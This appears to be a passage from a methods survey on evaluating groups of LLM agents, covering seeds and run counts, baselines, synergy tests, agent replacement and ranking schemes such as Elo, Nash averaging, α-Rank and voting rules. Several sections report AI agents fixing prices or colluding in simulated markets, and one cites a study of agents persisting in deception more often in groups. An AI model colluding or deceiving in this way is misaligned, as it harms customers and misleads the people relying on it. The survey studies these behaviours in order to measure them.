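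Researchers still often rely on very few runs. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for simulating societies, reports three economic forecasts from a single run each because repeating them would exceed a typical research budget. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran a simulated online forum 30 times with different seeds, on the grounds that variation between runs is part of what a simulation should describe.

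Using new seeds for every run shows how far chance alone can move the result. But when an evaluator compares two systems, giving both the same list of seeds can help. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) found that this makes comparisons more precise if a seed that favors one system also tends to favor the other. If both systems' results vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5 across seeds, the evaluator needs half as many runs as it would with separate seeds.

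Pairing may help little with language models. Some vendors do not let users set the seed, and even if the evaluator can fix the other random choices, such as who meets whom, one different sentence early in a run can make two matched groups diverge. The correlation between their results then falls toward zero, and pairing no longer reduces the number of runs needed.

Runs also have to last long enough for the outcome to settle. In several of the Gemini 1.5 Flash groups that Vallinder and Hughes tested, cooperation rose for some generations and then collapsed, so these groups would have counted as successes in a shorter experiment. In Anthropic's server experiment, most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, but dozens of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were still unresolved after four. If some runs have not settled by the time limit, the evaluator should count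 them separately rather than guess how they would have ended.

A group that has stopped changing may still be easy to disturb. Ashery and colleagues took groups that had already agreed on one name and added agents that always used the other. Claude groups changed their convention when 5 of the 24 agents were these added agents. In Llama 3 groups that had settled on the less favored name, one agent in 48 was enough.

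Rare, severe outcomes need a separate count because averages and medians can misrepresent them. Suppose that nine runs of a shared computer system receive 10,000 requests each and a tenth receives 2.4 million, as in Anthropic's most extreme run. The average is 249,000, which is far from the count in any run, and the median is 10,000, the same as if the failure had not happened. Even if no such failure appears in 40 runs, the rule of three still allows a rate of up to about 7%.

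The evaluator can look for such outcomes by starting runs close to the point where they might occur. In the purchasing market, the evaluator could script one or two buyers to bid low from the start and see how many it takes for the others to join them in fixing prices. These runs do not show how often that many buyers would start bidding low by chance, so the evaluator has to keep them out of the 12 in 40.

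## Finding a baseline for comparison

In the invented purchasing market, 12 of 40 runs ended in price fixing. More runs would make the 30% estimate more precise, but they would not show whether interaction between the buyers caused the price fixing. To test that, the evaluator needs a baseline in which the same models cannot observe one another. If they bid just as low, the behavior isn't emergent. To call the behavior harmful, the evaluator has to compare the bids with what competing buyers would have offered. When people say that a group of agents works better, the baseline is usually one agent doing the same job.

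| Baseline | What the comparison isolates | Why the baseline changes |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with the same information and budget | The effect of dividing the work | Newer models do more alone, and a budget can mean tokens, time or money |
| The same number of agents without communication | The effect of communication | The result depends on how the evaluator combines their separate answers |
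| A scripted policy | What the agents do beyond following a simple rule | Each environment needs its own script |
| A theoretical benchmark | The distance from competition or from the best possible result | It depends on the rules and the number of agents |
| A human group | How far the behavior is peculiar to AI agents | People differ in skill, motivation and instructions |
| An earlier model | The effect of changing the model | Vendors withdraw old models, and the software around them changes |

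Comparing a group with one agent can exaggerate the harm caused by interaction, because a group has more chances to misbehave. *When Agents Collude* (2026) measured how often seven models persisted in a deception, alone and in groups, under four sets of standing instructions and five kinds of pressure. Groups had the higher rate in all 20 combinations. How much of such a gap is emergent depends on the rule for counting a group as deceptive. Suppose a group of four counts as deceptive if any member deceives, and each agent deceives in 10% of runs regardless of what the others do. The group's rate will then be 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% without any interaction. Four agents working separately, counted by the same rule, would be a better baseline.

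### A search for software flaws

An experiment by Anthropic shows how much a result can shrink as the comparison becomes fairer. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic had independent agents search different sections of the code. Both methods used the model Mythos Preview.

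| | Communicating group | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws in core directories per million tokens | About 5 | 3.2 |

The group found almost 13 times as many flaws as the separate agents, but only three times as many per token. Anthropic had also told the separate agents to focus on each project's core directories, while the group could search anywhere and found about half its flaws outside them. Counting only flaws in the core directories, Anthropic considers the two yields comparable.

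The group's yield is still higher on these rough figures, and it may be understated, because the 27 million tokens include those the group spent outside the core directories. But the separate agents found only 21 flaws, so chance alone could put their true yield anywhere between about 2 and 5 per million tokens. It is also unknown whether they would have kept finding flaws at the same rate with four times the budget.

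Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary because they found only 12 flaws in common. The separate agents did miss 254 of the group's 266 flaws, but the group found 12 of the separate agents' 21, so the description fits the separate agents' list less well.

A company choosing between these two procedures can reasonably count all 266 flaws, because the freedom to search anywhere is part of the procedure. Showing that communication helped would require another condition, in which 45 agents have the same freedom and number of tokens but no forum. The agents in the group built tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw, which may have helped, but separate agents might also have done some of this.

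### Matching the computation

The number of tokens used matters in such comparisons because a model often does better when it gets more attempts. In self-consistency, an evaluator asks one model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. The model makes each attempt without seeing the others, so a group that debates has to outperform this vote before an evaluator can attribute the improvement to communication.

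In an experiment by Choi and colleagues (2025), a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, and a vote on the answers those agents gave before debating was right 74.7% of the time. Debate therefore looks useful when compared with a single answer but not when compared with the vote, which also took less computation because it needed no debate.

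Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, collected this experiment and others from nine studies, with 516 multi-agent configurations. In 123 comparisons, a group beat a single answer and the study also reported a baseline with repeated sampling. The group's advantage disappeared against that baseline in 53 of these comparisons, although in most of the 53 its advantage over a single answer was already too small to distinguish from chance. Groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than baselines with repeated sampling or a matched budget.

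That average describes the nine studies better than it describes the field, because six of them were designed as skeptical audits and one supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. In the 114 comparisons that explicitly matched a resource, groups trailed by only 1.2 points.

Budgets are hard to match exactly, but *PACE* has a useful rule for unequal ones. An evaluator who claims that a group gains from communication needs a baseline that used at least as much of the chosen resource as the group. A baseline that used no more than the group and did at least as well is enough to rule out a gain. The vote by Choi and colleagues meets this second condition.

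For a debate, the evaluator can calculate how many separate answers cost the same number of tokens. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and in each round after the first, every agent reads the others' latest answers. The equivalent number of separate answers is

k = KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

Here r is the length of an answer divided by the combined length of the prompt and the answer. KT is the number of answers the agents write, and the remaining term accounts for the answers they read. With five agents, three rounds and r = 0.2, k is 15 + 8 = 23. That debate would use more than four times as many tokens as a vote of five.

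Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested such a debate on general-knowledge and reasoning questions, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Its accuracy was 1.5 points below that of voting with the same amount of compute, with an interval from 6.5 points below to 3.5 above. The difference in unanimous wrong answers was larger. The debaters were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers. This matters to evaluators who treat agreement among agents as a sign of reliability.

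There is a theoretical reason to expect one agent to do well. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start with an agent that has all the relevant information, C. If other agents receive only messages M written from C, the messages cannot contain more information about the correct answer, Y:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An agent with C could write the messages itself and then answer from them, so the best possible single agent is at least as accurate as the best possible group.

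Tran and Kiela gave single agents and groups equal limits on thinking tokens and asked them questions that required combining several facts. The single agent did best, or statistically tied for best, at every limit except the lowest, 100 tokens. Real agents use their information imperfectly, though, and a model that loses track of a long text may benefit from dividing it among several agents.

Even equal token limits did not guarantee equal computation. With Gemini 2.5, the single agent's visible thinking stopped well short of the limit, while groups produced more visible thinking because they called the model several times. An evaluator should therefore record how many tokens each system used as well as its limit.

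Some tasks do favor groups. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of group in 260 configurations, using the same tools, prompts and computational budgets. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a group with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than the single agent. On planning tasks where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of group scored lower than the single agent, by between 39% and 70%. The 70% drop came from agents that worked independently, so communication between agents did reduce the loss.

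Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent solved more than about 45% of a task. A newer model can therefore raise the baseline above a group that used to beat it, even if the group performs as well as before. But weak models do not always benefit from working in a group. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) compared eleven models with their own solo results and found that the weakest succeeded roughly half as often when they had to coordinate.

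Anchan and Sen (2026) offer a plausible explanation for such disagreements in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. In their model, dividing a task helps when the errors agents avoid by working with shorter texts outweigh those they introduce by handing work to one another. Repeated attempts help only if they fail in different ways. Studies that emphasize different sources of error can therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be right.

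This may explain why *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found groups more efficient under matched budgets, especially on harder tasks, while *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found a team only 1.5 points ahead, a difference well within chance. The team in the second study only tied with the single agent even when the team had two to three times as much computation.

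The result of a comparison can also depend on whether the evaluator counts total output or output per agent. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), groups of ten o3-mini agents completed an average of 103 tasks, while groups of twenty completed 187, or about 9% fewer per agent.

### Splitting the facts among the agents

Tran and Kiela's argument assumes that one agent could have all the information. Purchasing agents for rival companies will never have all of it, so in such cases the single-agent baseline measures what the group could achieve if it shared everything.

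Anthropic tested this with a "hidden profile", a task from research on human groups. Four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts given to all four agents favored the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that, when pooled, supported the right one. The agents discussed the choice, then voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes with each model and also gave all the facts to a single agent for comparison.

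Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%. Single agents with all the facts scored close to 100%. So the groups failed because agents did not share their private facts or did not give them enough weight. Human groups have the same weakness, since their discussions tend to settle on what everyone already knows.

The gap does not show whether discussion helped. Although the agents chose between two options, the chance level for a group is below 50%, because Anthropic counted an episode as correct when the right option won a majority. If four agents each tossed a coin, at least three would pick the right option in 5 of 16 cases, or 31%. Some groups in the 17–36% range may therefore have done no worse than random voters. Agents that voted without any discussion would be a more informative baseline, because the facts they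 all share favor the wrong answer.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran that comparison on a similar task with five agents and four options, again using the small Llama model. The experiment also included a placebo debate, in which agents received messages about unrelated cases.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the facts | 92.5% |
| Random choice | 25.0% |
| Placebo debate | 24.8% |
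| Debate | 18.2% |
| Vote of five separate answers | 7.7% |
| Vote of 30 separate answers | 1.0% |

The 30 answers used for voting took almost as many tokens as the debate, so communication seems to have raised accuracy from 1% to 18%. But irrelevant placebo messages raised it further. Most agents began with the wrong option. When all four of an agent's peers also named that option, the agent switched only 4% of the time in the real debate, compared with 63% with the placebo messages. Part of the debate's advantage over voting may therefore come from disturbing a wrong consensus rather than from sharing facts, since every agent mentioned all its private facts in only 6% of cases.

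The placebo was imperfect. It used 48% more tokens than the debate, and because the same four names appeared in every case, agents could mistake an irrelevant message for a relevant one. A small model's failure to share facts is also weak evidence about Mythos 5.

### What identical prices mean

Anthropic describes the identical prices that its sellers reached through the public listings board as collusion. That may be right, but competition can also produce identical prices. Each seller bought the product for 10. Buyers choose the cheapest of identical products, so a seller can undercut a shared price of 15 by a penny and take every sale. If all the sellers reason this way, they end up at the same price, just above 10.

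The level of the price is therefore more informative than the match. Suppose that buyers purchase 50 − p units at price p. The sellers' joint profit is (p − 10)(50 − p), which is highest at a price of 30. The evaluator can then place any observed price on a scale like Lee's for profits, from the competitive price to the joint-profit price:

(observed price − 10) / (30 − 10)

A shared price of 11 scores 5%, which looks like competition, and a shared price of 28 scores 90%. Anthropic does not report the level its sellers reached without private messages.

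Even a price of 28 could have two explanations. The sellers may be colluding tacitly, which means that each keeps its price high because it expects the others to do the same and to retaliate if it doesn't. Or copies of one model may separately conclude that 28 is a sensible price. To tell these apart, the evaluator can run the same agents without letting them observe one another. This requires hiding the listings board and either hiding the sales figures or replacing them with figures that don't depend on the other sellers. Otherwise, a seller whose sales suddenly stop can infer that someone has undercut it.

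| Prices when sellers observe one another | Prices when they cannot | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All near 10 | Any | Competition |
| All at 28 | All at 28 | The copies reason alike |
| All at 28 | Lower or scattered | Sellers respond to one another's prices |

Anthropic reports no such control. Even if its results fell in the last row, sellers might be copying the listed price without a strategy. The evaluator could then script one seller to undercut the others for a few rounds. If the others also cut their prices and later returned to 28, this would suggest retaliation that protects a high price.

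Customers pay 28 whether the sellers collude or just reason alike, so the harm should be measured against the competitive price. Measuring emergence requires a comparison with agents that cannot observe one another. A regulator would need both baselines to decide how to respond, since hiding rivals' prices would not lower the price set by copies that reason alike.

### Statistical tests for emergence

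Some researchers look for emergence in the record of a group's actions, without running a separate baseline. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes that a group's behavior counts as emergent only if it contains synergy, which is information that the agents provide about an outcome together but not separately.

For example, suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random and succeed only if their choices differ. One agent's choice reveals nothing about whether they succeeded, but the two choices together settle it. Information that either agent's behavior would provide alone is called redundancy. For two agents with actions X₁ and X₂ and an outcome Y,

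synergy = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y) + redundancy

The evaluator can estimate the three I terms from data but must choose a definition of redundancy, and researchers have not agreed on one. If the three terms are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 bits, synergy equals 0.1 bits plus the redundancy. A common definition sets redundancy to the smaller of the two individual terms, here 0.2 bits, which gives a synergy of 0.3 bits. A definition that set redundancy to zero would give 0.1 bits.

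*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied such measures to a guessing game. Ten agents each name a number from 0 to 50, and the sum has to match a hidden target. After each round, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They cannot communicate or see one another's guesses. If all ten raise their guesses by 1, the sum rises by 10, so agents that behave identically keep overshooting. Human groups reliably solve this game by taking on different roles.

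Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. The agents received basic instructions, or a persona as well, or a persona and advice to think about what the others might do. The groups' success rates did not differ significantly. To detect synergy, Riedl used two main measures. One asks how well the current actions of two agents together predict their next actions. The other compares the group's error, V, with the guesses of its n members:

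S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(Xₙ now; V next)]

A positive S means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the separate guesses do, even when their contributions are added up.

Any such measure can be positive by chance, especially in short games, so Riedl compared the results with shuffled data. Swapping guesses among agents within each round keeps every group total but destroys stable roles. Rearranging short blocks of rounds keeps the roles within each block but breaks up longer sequences. Another method shifts each agent's record by a different number of rounds, which preserves the agent's habits but removes its responses to the others. If the real data score higher than nearly all the altered versions, chance is an unlikely explanation. But the agents could still be moving together just because they react to the same feedback.

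To allow for this, Riedl also used a scripted baseline, a group of agents that search for the target by halving the remaining range. Subtracting their behavior changed the conclusion. The table gives p-values for the test on pairs of agents, with the guesses sorted into three ranges. A low p-value is evidence of synergy.

| Condition | After removing steady trends over time | After removing the scripted behavior |
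|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Persona | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Persona and advice to think about others | 0.991 | 0.025 |

Riedl considers the scripted baseline the stricter test and concludes that only the advice to think about others produced coordination that simple feedback cannot explain. That is reasonable, but a p-value of 0.025 is modest evidence when three conditions were tested, and the same groups clearly failed the other version of the test.

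An evaluator also could not use the test to decide whether one particular group had coordinated. On the measure S, only about 3.5% of single runs had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The combined test of all 600 runs was still highly significant, which can happen if many runs lean slightly in the same direction.

Lack of data is a large part of the problem. With three ranges, two agents have 9 possible joint actions per round, which makes 81 combinations across two consecutive rounds, but a 15-round game provides only 14 observations. Analyzing more agents together makes this worse, and a full decomposition becomes impractical for six or more. Riedl therefore studied mainly pairs and some groups of three, which can miss synergy that involves more agents. Riedl and Rosas add that the result depends on which parts, outcome and time span the evaluator chooses.

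The definition is a more serious limitation for safety tests. If four purchasing agents learn from one another to bid low and all bid alike, each agent's bids predict the market equally well. Their behavior is redundant, so S could be strongly negative even though the price fixing appeared only when they interacted. Synergy measures are therefore better at detecting a division of labor than at detecting conformity, and they cannot replace a comparison with agents that never interacted.

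### Replacing one agent at a time

Once an evaluator knows that a group behaves differently from its baseline, replacing its members can show which of them matter. The evaluator swaps one agent for a standard substitute, such as a scripted competitive bidder, and runs the group again:

contribution of an agent = result of the full group − result with that agent replaced

Suppose that four agents, W, X, Y and Z, fix prices in 60% of runs, but only if X, Y and Z are all present. Replacing W changes nothing, while replacing any of the others lowers the rate to zero. X, Y and Z therefore each have a contribution of 60 percentage points, for a total of 180 when there are only 60 to explain. Each figure correctly shows that the agent is necessary in this group, but it can't be read as the agent's share of responsibility for the price fixing.

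If X needs only one of Y and Z, replacing either Y or Z alone changes nothing, so neither appears to contribute. The evaluator has to replace both together to detect their contribution. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, handles both cases by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the evaluator could replace the members. When all three are necessary, each gets 20 points. When X needs only one of the other two, X gets 40 points and Y and Z get 10 each. The calculation requires results for all 2⁴ = 16 combinations of original and replaced agents, or 4,800 runs at 300 runs per combination.

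The choice of substitute also affects the result. A scripted bidder that always competes may break up price fixing that another language model would have joined, so the evaluator should try more than one substitute and report which ones they used.

Evaluators can also replace agents to test an explanation for a group's success. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) examined a system that assigns expert roles to its agents. On difficult science questions, the team scored 53.4% with roles suited to the task and 54.4% when every agent was a generic assistant, so the expert roles do not explain its performance. The system's own importance scores also tended to be higher for the first agent, regardless of its role or model. Evaluators should therefore repeat the replacements with the agents in different positions, to avoid crediting or blaming an agent for its place in the order.

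## Combining results into a score or ranking

A full test produces one result for every combination of agents and environment. Ten purchasing models tested in markets of four across 16 environments produce 715 × 16 = 11,440 results. Few people would read a table that long, so evaluators usually reduce it to one number per agent. The method they choose can change the ranking. In the Concordia final, the agent that had led in the unseen scenarios ranked last by Elo but fourth by three voting methods.

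### How Elo works

Elo is the most familiar of these methods. It gives each agent a rating r, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one agent will beat the other:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

Equal ratings mean an even contest, and a lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of winning. After each game, the evaluator updates both ratings:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted result)

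The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is often 16 or 32. With K = 32, an agent rated 200 points above its opponent gains about 8 points if it wins and drops about 24 if it loses.

Balduzzi and colleagues showed that the ratings settle when each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair plays equally often, the ratings therefore depend only on how many games each agent won, not on which agents it beat.

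### When the results form a cycle

This causes problems when results are non-transitive, meaning that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Balduzzi and colleagues found such a cycle among three Go programs. Two were versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one built on a policy network, which proposes moves, and the other on a value network, which evaluates positions. The third was Zen, an unrelated program. The last column of the table shows multidimensional Elo, an extension of Elo.

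| Match | Actual win rate of the program named first | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

The Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three matches. Any ranking of these programs must get at least one wrong, because whichever program comes first loses to one of the others. The ratings probably got a second match wrong because the policy version's perfect record against Zen raised its total score and therefore its rating. The ratings also reflect games against five other versions of AlphaGo.

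*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar case from about a million simulated soccer matches among ten teams. Elo ranked team B first, with 1084 points, and team A fifth, with 1016, which implied that B would beat A 62% of the time. B won only 40.3% of their matches, and A won or drew the other 59.7%. Counting each draw as half a win, as Elo usually does, would narrow the gap slightly. B won or drew 71.1% of its matches against a third team, C, which won or drew 65.3% of its matches against A. An evaluator choosing by rating would have picked B even for a match against A.

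Multidimensional Elo can represent cycles because it gives each agent a position on a plane, (x, y), as well as a rating:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = r_i − r_j + x_i y_j − y_i x_j

In rock-paper-scissors, all three agents have the same rating, so only their positions matter. If the evaluator spaces rock, scissors and paper evenly, in that order, counterclockwise around a circle of radius 2, the formula gives each agent a 97% chance of beating the next. More complicated cycles need more planes, and each plane adds two numbers per agent.

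Across all eight Go programs, the extension reduced the overall error in predicted win rates from 0.85 to 0.35. Some improvement was to be expected, because it describes the 28 win rates with three numbers per program instead of one. An evaluator can use the extension to predict individual matches, but it doesn't establish which agent is best, and ranking agents by r alone would again ignore the cycle.

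### When some agents are copies

Elo's other fault is that including several copies of one agent in a test can change the other agents' ratings. Suppose rock, paper and scissors play one another, and each wins one of its two matches, for an average of 0.5. The evaluator then adds two more copies of scissors, and all three copies draw with one another. Rock now beats three of its four opponents, which raises its average to 0.75.

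| Agent | Average with one scissors | Average with three scissors | Elo with three scissors | Nash average with three scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.5 | 0.75 | +158 | 0.5 |
| Paper | 0.5 | 0.25 | −158 | 0.5 |
| Each scissors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

No agent has changed, but rock now leads paper by 316 Elo points. That lead implies an 86% chance that rock beats paper, although rock always loses to paper.

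Copies of an agent also distort Elo ratings when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52%, and A beats C 90%. With one copy of each agent, Elo predicts that A will beat C about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to 63% because the close matches with B now dominate the ratings.

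Developers release many variants of the same language model. A test that includes five versions of one model and one version of each rival gives extra weight to success against that model. Anyone who can submit agents could also raise a favorite's rating by entering several copies of an agent that the favorite beats.

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to remove the effect of copies. It has three steps:

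1. Treat the table of results as a game in which two players each choose an agent, or a random mix of agents, and the better choice wins.
2. Find the mix that no other choice beats on average. If several mixes qualify, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
3. Rate every agent by its average result against that mix.

With one copy of each agent, the unbeatable mix gives each a weight of one third. With three copies of scissors, rock and paper keep their thirds, and the three copies share the remaining third, or one ninth each. Rock's rating against this mix is then

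1/3 × 0.5 (against itself) + 1/3 × 0 (against paper) + 3 × 1/9 × 1 (against scissors) = 0.5

Paper and scissors also get 0.5, which restores the tie.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the weights can jump after a tiny change in the results. Suppose agent 1 beats agent 2, and agent 2 beats agent 3, each in 82% of games. If agent 3 beats agent 1 in 50.5% of games, the results form a cycle and all three agents tie. If agent 3 wins only 49.5%, there is no cycle, and agent 1 gets all the weight. Agent 3 then comes a close second, and agent 2 drops far behind, with a rating equal to its 18% win rate against agent 1. An evaluator would need about 38,000 games between agents 1 and 3 to measure their win rate to within half a percentage point, so chance could easily decide which ranking appears.

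Nash averaging can also discard most of the data. When evaluators apply it to agents and tasks, it gives weight to the tasks that hold down the best agents' scores. Lanctot and colleagues used it on eight agents tested on 54 Atari games, and it gave weight to only four games. After they added a human player and an agent that acts at random, it again used four games, but only one of them was from the first set. On an eight-task benchmark of language-model agents, it gave most of the weight to the one task in which GPT-4 was not first, so GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

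Elo may still be good enough in practice. Despite its known faults, it consistently reduced ranking error in Lanctot and colleagues' 2026 comparison of ranking methods. But the agents in that comparison did not interact, and nobody added copies on purpose.

### Ranking by survival with α-Rank

α-Rank, which Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, introduced, handles cycles by asking which agents would remain in use if successful agents kept replacing unsuccessful ones. Unlike Nash averaging, it also works for games with many players and for games in which the players have different roles. It has four steps:

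1. Imagine a population of m individuals for each role in the game, all of which use the same agent.
2. Let one individual in one population switch to another agent, and calculate the chance that the newcomer eventually replaces the old agent throughout that population.
3. Repeat this for every possible switch from every possible combination of agents.
4. Calculate the share of time that the populations spend with each combination in the long run, and rank by that share.

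*Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025), which applies α-Rank to games that unfold over several steps, gives the formula for the second step:

chance of takeover = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−αmΔ))

Δ is how much more the newcomer earns than the agent it would replace, and α controls how strongly earnings affect survival. With m = 50 and α = 0.1, a newcomer takes over about 9.6% of the time if it earns 1 point more, 2% if it earns the same, and about 0.07% if it earns 1 point less.

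α-Rank gives rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each because each replaces another in turn. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes an open-source library for games research that includes α-Rank, lists this as an advantage over Elo. It recommends a high value of α, but then only the sign of the payoff difference Δ matters, so an agent that earns one cent more than its rival replaces it as surely as one that earns a thousand dollars more.

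Copies still affect the result. With three copies of scissors and a high α, a single population spends 3/7 of its time on rock, 1/7 on paper and 1/7 on each copy of scissors. Paper disappears quickly because a random switch now leads to scissors three times as often. Rock therefore ranks first, as it does under Elo.

α-Rank also becomes expensive as the number of roles grows. For the 10,000 ways to assign ten models to four distinct roles, the calculation needs a table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. *αᵅ-Rank* (2019) proposes an approximate method for larger problems. Most of the table is empty, because from any assignment only 36 others can be reached by replacing one agent. For an evaluator of language models, running all 10,000 groups would cost far more than the calculation.

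### Treating each test as a vote

Results from different environments often have different units, such as dollars in a market and points in a game. Adding them gives the most weight to whichever environment has the largest numbers. Lanctot and colleagues avoid this by treating each environment as a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst. The evaluator then combines the rankings with a voting rule.

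The choice of rule matters. Suppose A does better than B in three of five environments, and B does better than A in the other two. Most people would put A first. The evaluator then adds C, a slightly weaker version of B that always ranks directly behind it:

| Number of environments | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |

The Borda rule gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and none for third. A gets 6 points and B gets 7, so adding a weak copy of B has put B first. The Copeland rule compares the agents in pairs. A beats each of the others in three of the five environments, so it stays first.

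| Voting rule | Always picks an agent that beats every other in pairs | Unaffected by near-copies | Computing steps for m agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | No | No | About m |
| Copeland | Yes | No | About m² |
| Schulze | Yes | Yes | About m³ |
| Kemeny-Young | Yes | No | About m! |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | A power of m |

Kemeny-Young picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise results. The number of possible rankings grows quickly, from about 3.6 million for ten agents to more than 10^18 for twenty. The Schulze rule also counts indirect victories, such as A's victory over C when A beats B and B beats C.

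Lanctot and colleagues prefer maximal lotteries. For each pair of agents, A and B, the evaluator counts how many more environments favor A than favor B, and then finds the unbeatable mix of agents, as in Nash averaging. An agent that beats every other agent gets all the weight, while agents in a cycle share it. To get a full ranking, the evaluator removes the winners and repeats the calculation with the rest.

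Votes can also come from individual runs, which makes the approach practical for large groups. Lanctot and colleagues tested it on 31,049 games of Diplomacy, in which seven people negotiate, form alliances and break them. For each of 50 random splits of the data, they ranked players using 28,049 games and predicted the finishing order in the other 3,000. Copeland made significantly fewer errors than Elo, and Borda made more errors than Elo. The players were people, though, and each vote recorded only how many territories each player held at the end of the game.

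The drawback of using votes is that they ignore the size of a difference. If agent A fixes prices in 1% of runs and agent B in 2%, the environment counts as one vote for A, just as it would if B fixed prices in 90% of runs.

### Ratings for mixed motives and many players

Nash averaging assumes two players with opposed interests, while the purchasing market has four buyers who can gain at the same time. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced what they describe as the first rating that ignores copies and works with any number of players and any mix of motives.

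To see how it works, imagine a coordinator who assigns an agent to each company according to a random plan. The plan is stable if no company could earn more on average by ignoring it and always using one particular agent. Economists call such a plan a coarse correlated equilibrium. An agent's rating is the average change in a company's earnings if that company alone always used the agent:

rating of agent a = average of (earnings with a − earnings under the plan)

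No rating can be above zero under a stable plan. Marris and colleagues choose the stable plan that makes the highest rating as low as possible. They then fix the ratings at that value and repeat the step for the remaining agents. Adding an exact copy of an agent repeats a condition the plan already meets, so the other ratings stay the same.

Deviation ratings were tested on a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, in which both players lose points if they make the same choice. Simple averaging ranked rock first, but it ranked scissors first when the population was filled with strategies that mostly played paper. The deviation ratings remained tied in both cases.

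Marris and colleagues also rated language models on LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks. They turned the scores into a three-player game. Two players each choose a model and earn the amount by which its score exceeds the other's. The third chooses a task and earns more when the gap is larger, so it favors tasks that separate the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first place. Each had a different strength. Claude's, for example, was generating code, and Gemini's was summarizing.

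The scores date from August 2024. The models answered the tasks separately, so the example shows a way to combine benchmark scores but doesn't measure how the models behave in groups. For the purchasing market, the method would need the earnings from every possible group, including those the evaluator lacked the resources to run.

### TrueSkill and total reward in MindGames

MindGames used TrueSkill, which extends the idea behind Elo to teams and to games with more than two players. TrueSkill tracks an estimate of each agent's skill, which starts at 25, and the uncertainty around that estimate, which starts at about 8.3. A surprising result changes the estimate more than an expected one.

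*MINDGAMES* compares these TrueSkill ratings with total reward, which is roughly wins minus losses. Across Colonel Blotto, Codenames and the prisoner's dilemma, total rewards ranged from about −120 to more than +150, while ratings stayed between about 0 and 50. In Secret Mafia, small models had positive ratings but total rewards near zero. Agents in the unlimited division had higher rewards but lower ratings than the small models, so the two measures ranked the divisions in opposite orders.

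The organizers attribute part of this to how the platform chose opponents. If an agent meets only opponents with similar ratings, it wins about half its games and its total reward stays near zero, however skilled it is. Agents could also gain rating points from opponents' invalid moves, which were common in Secret Mafia.

Another weakness of total reward is that it grows with the number of games. An agent that wins 60% of 100 games has a total of 20, while one that wins 60% of 250 games has 50. The three leading small-model agents played 98, 105 and 243 games of Colonel Blotto, so average reward per game would have been a fairer comparison. The reversal between divisions is also hard to interpret because each division had a different pool of opponents. The organizers advise comparing agents mainly within a division.

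Even within a division, the overall score hid differences between games. For the small models, it was the average of three TrueSkill ratings:

| Team | Colonel Blotto | Prisoner's dilemma | Codenames | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In2AI | 36.8 | 39.3 | 26.6 | 34.2 |
| STARS | 31.8 | 25.1 | 23.5 | 26.8 |
| RLGaming | 29.8 | 19.3 | 28.2 | 25.8 |

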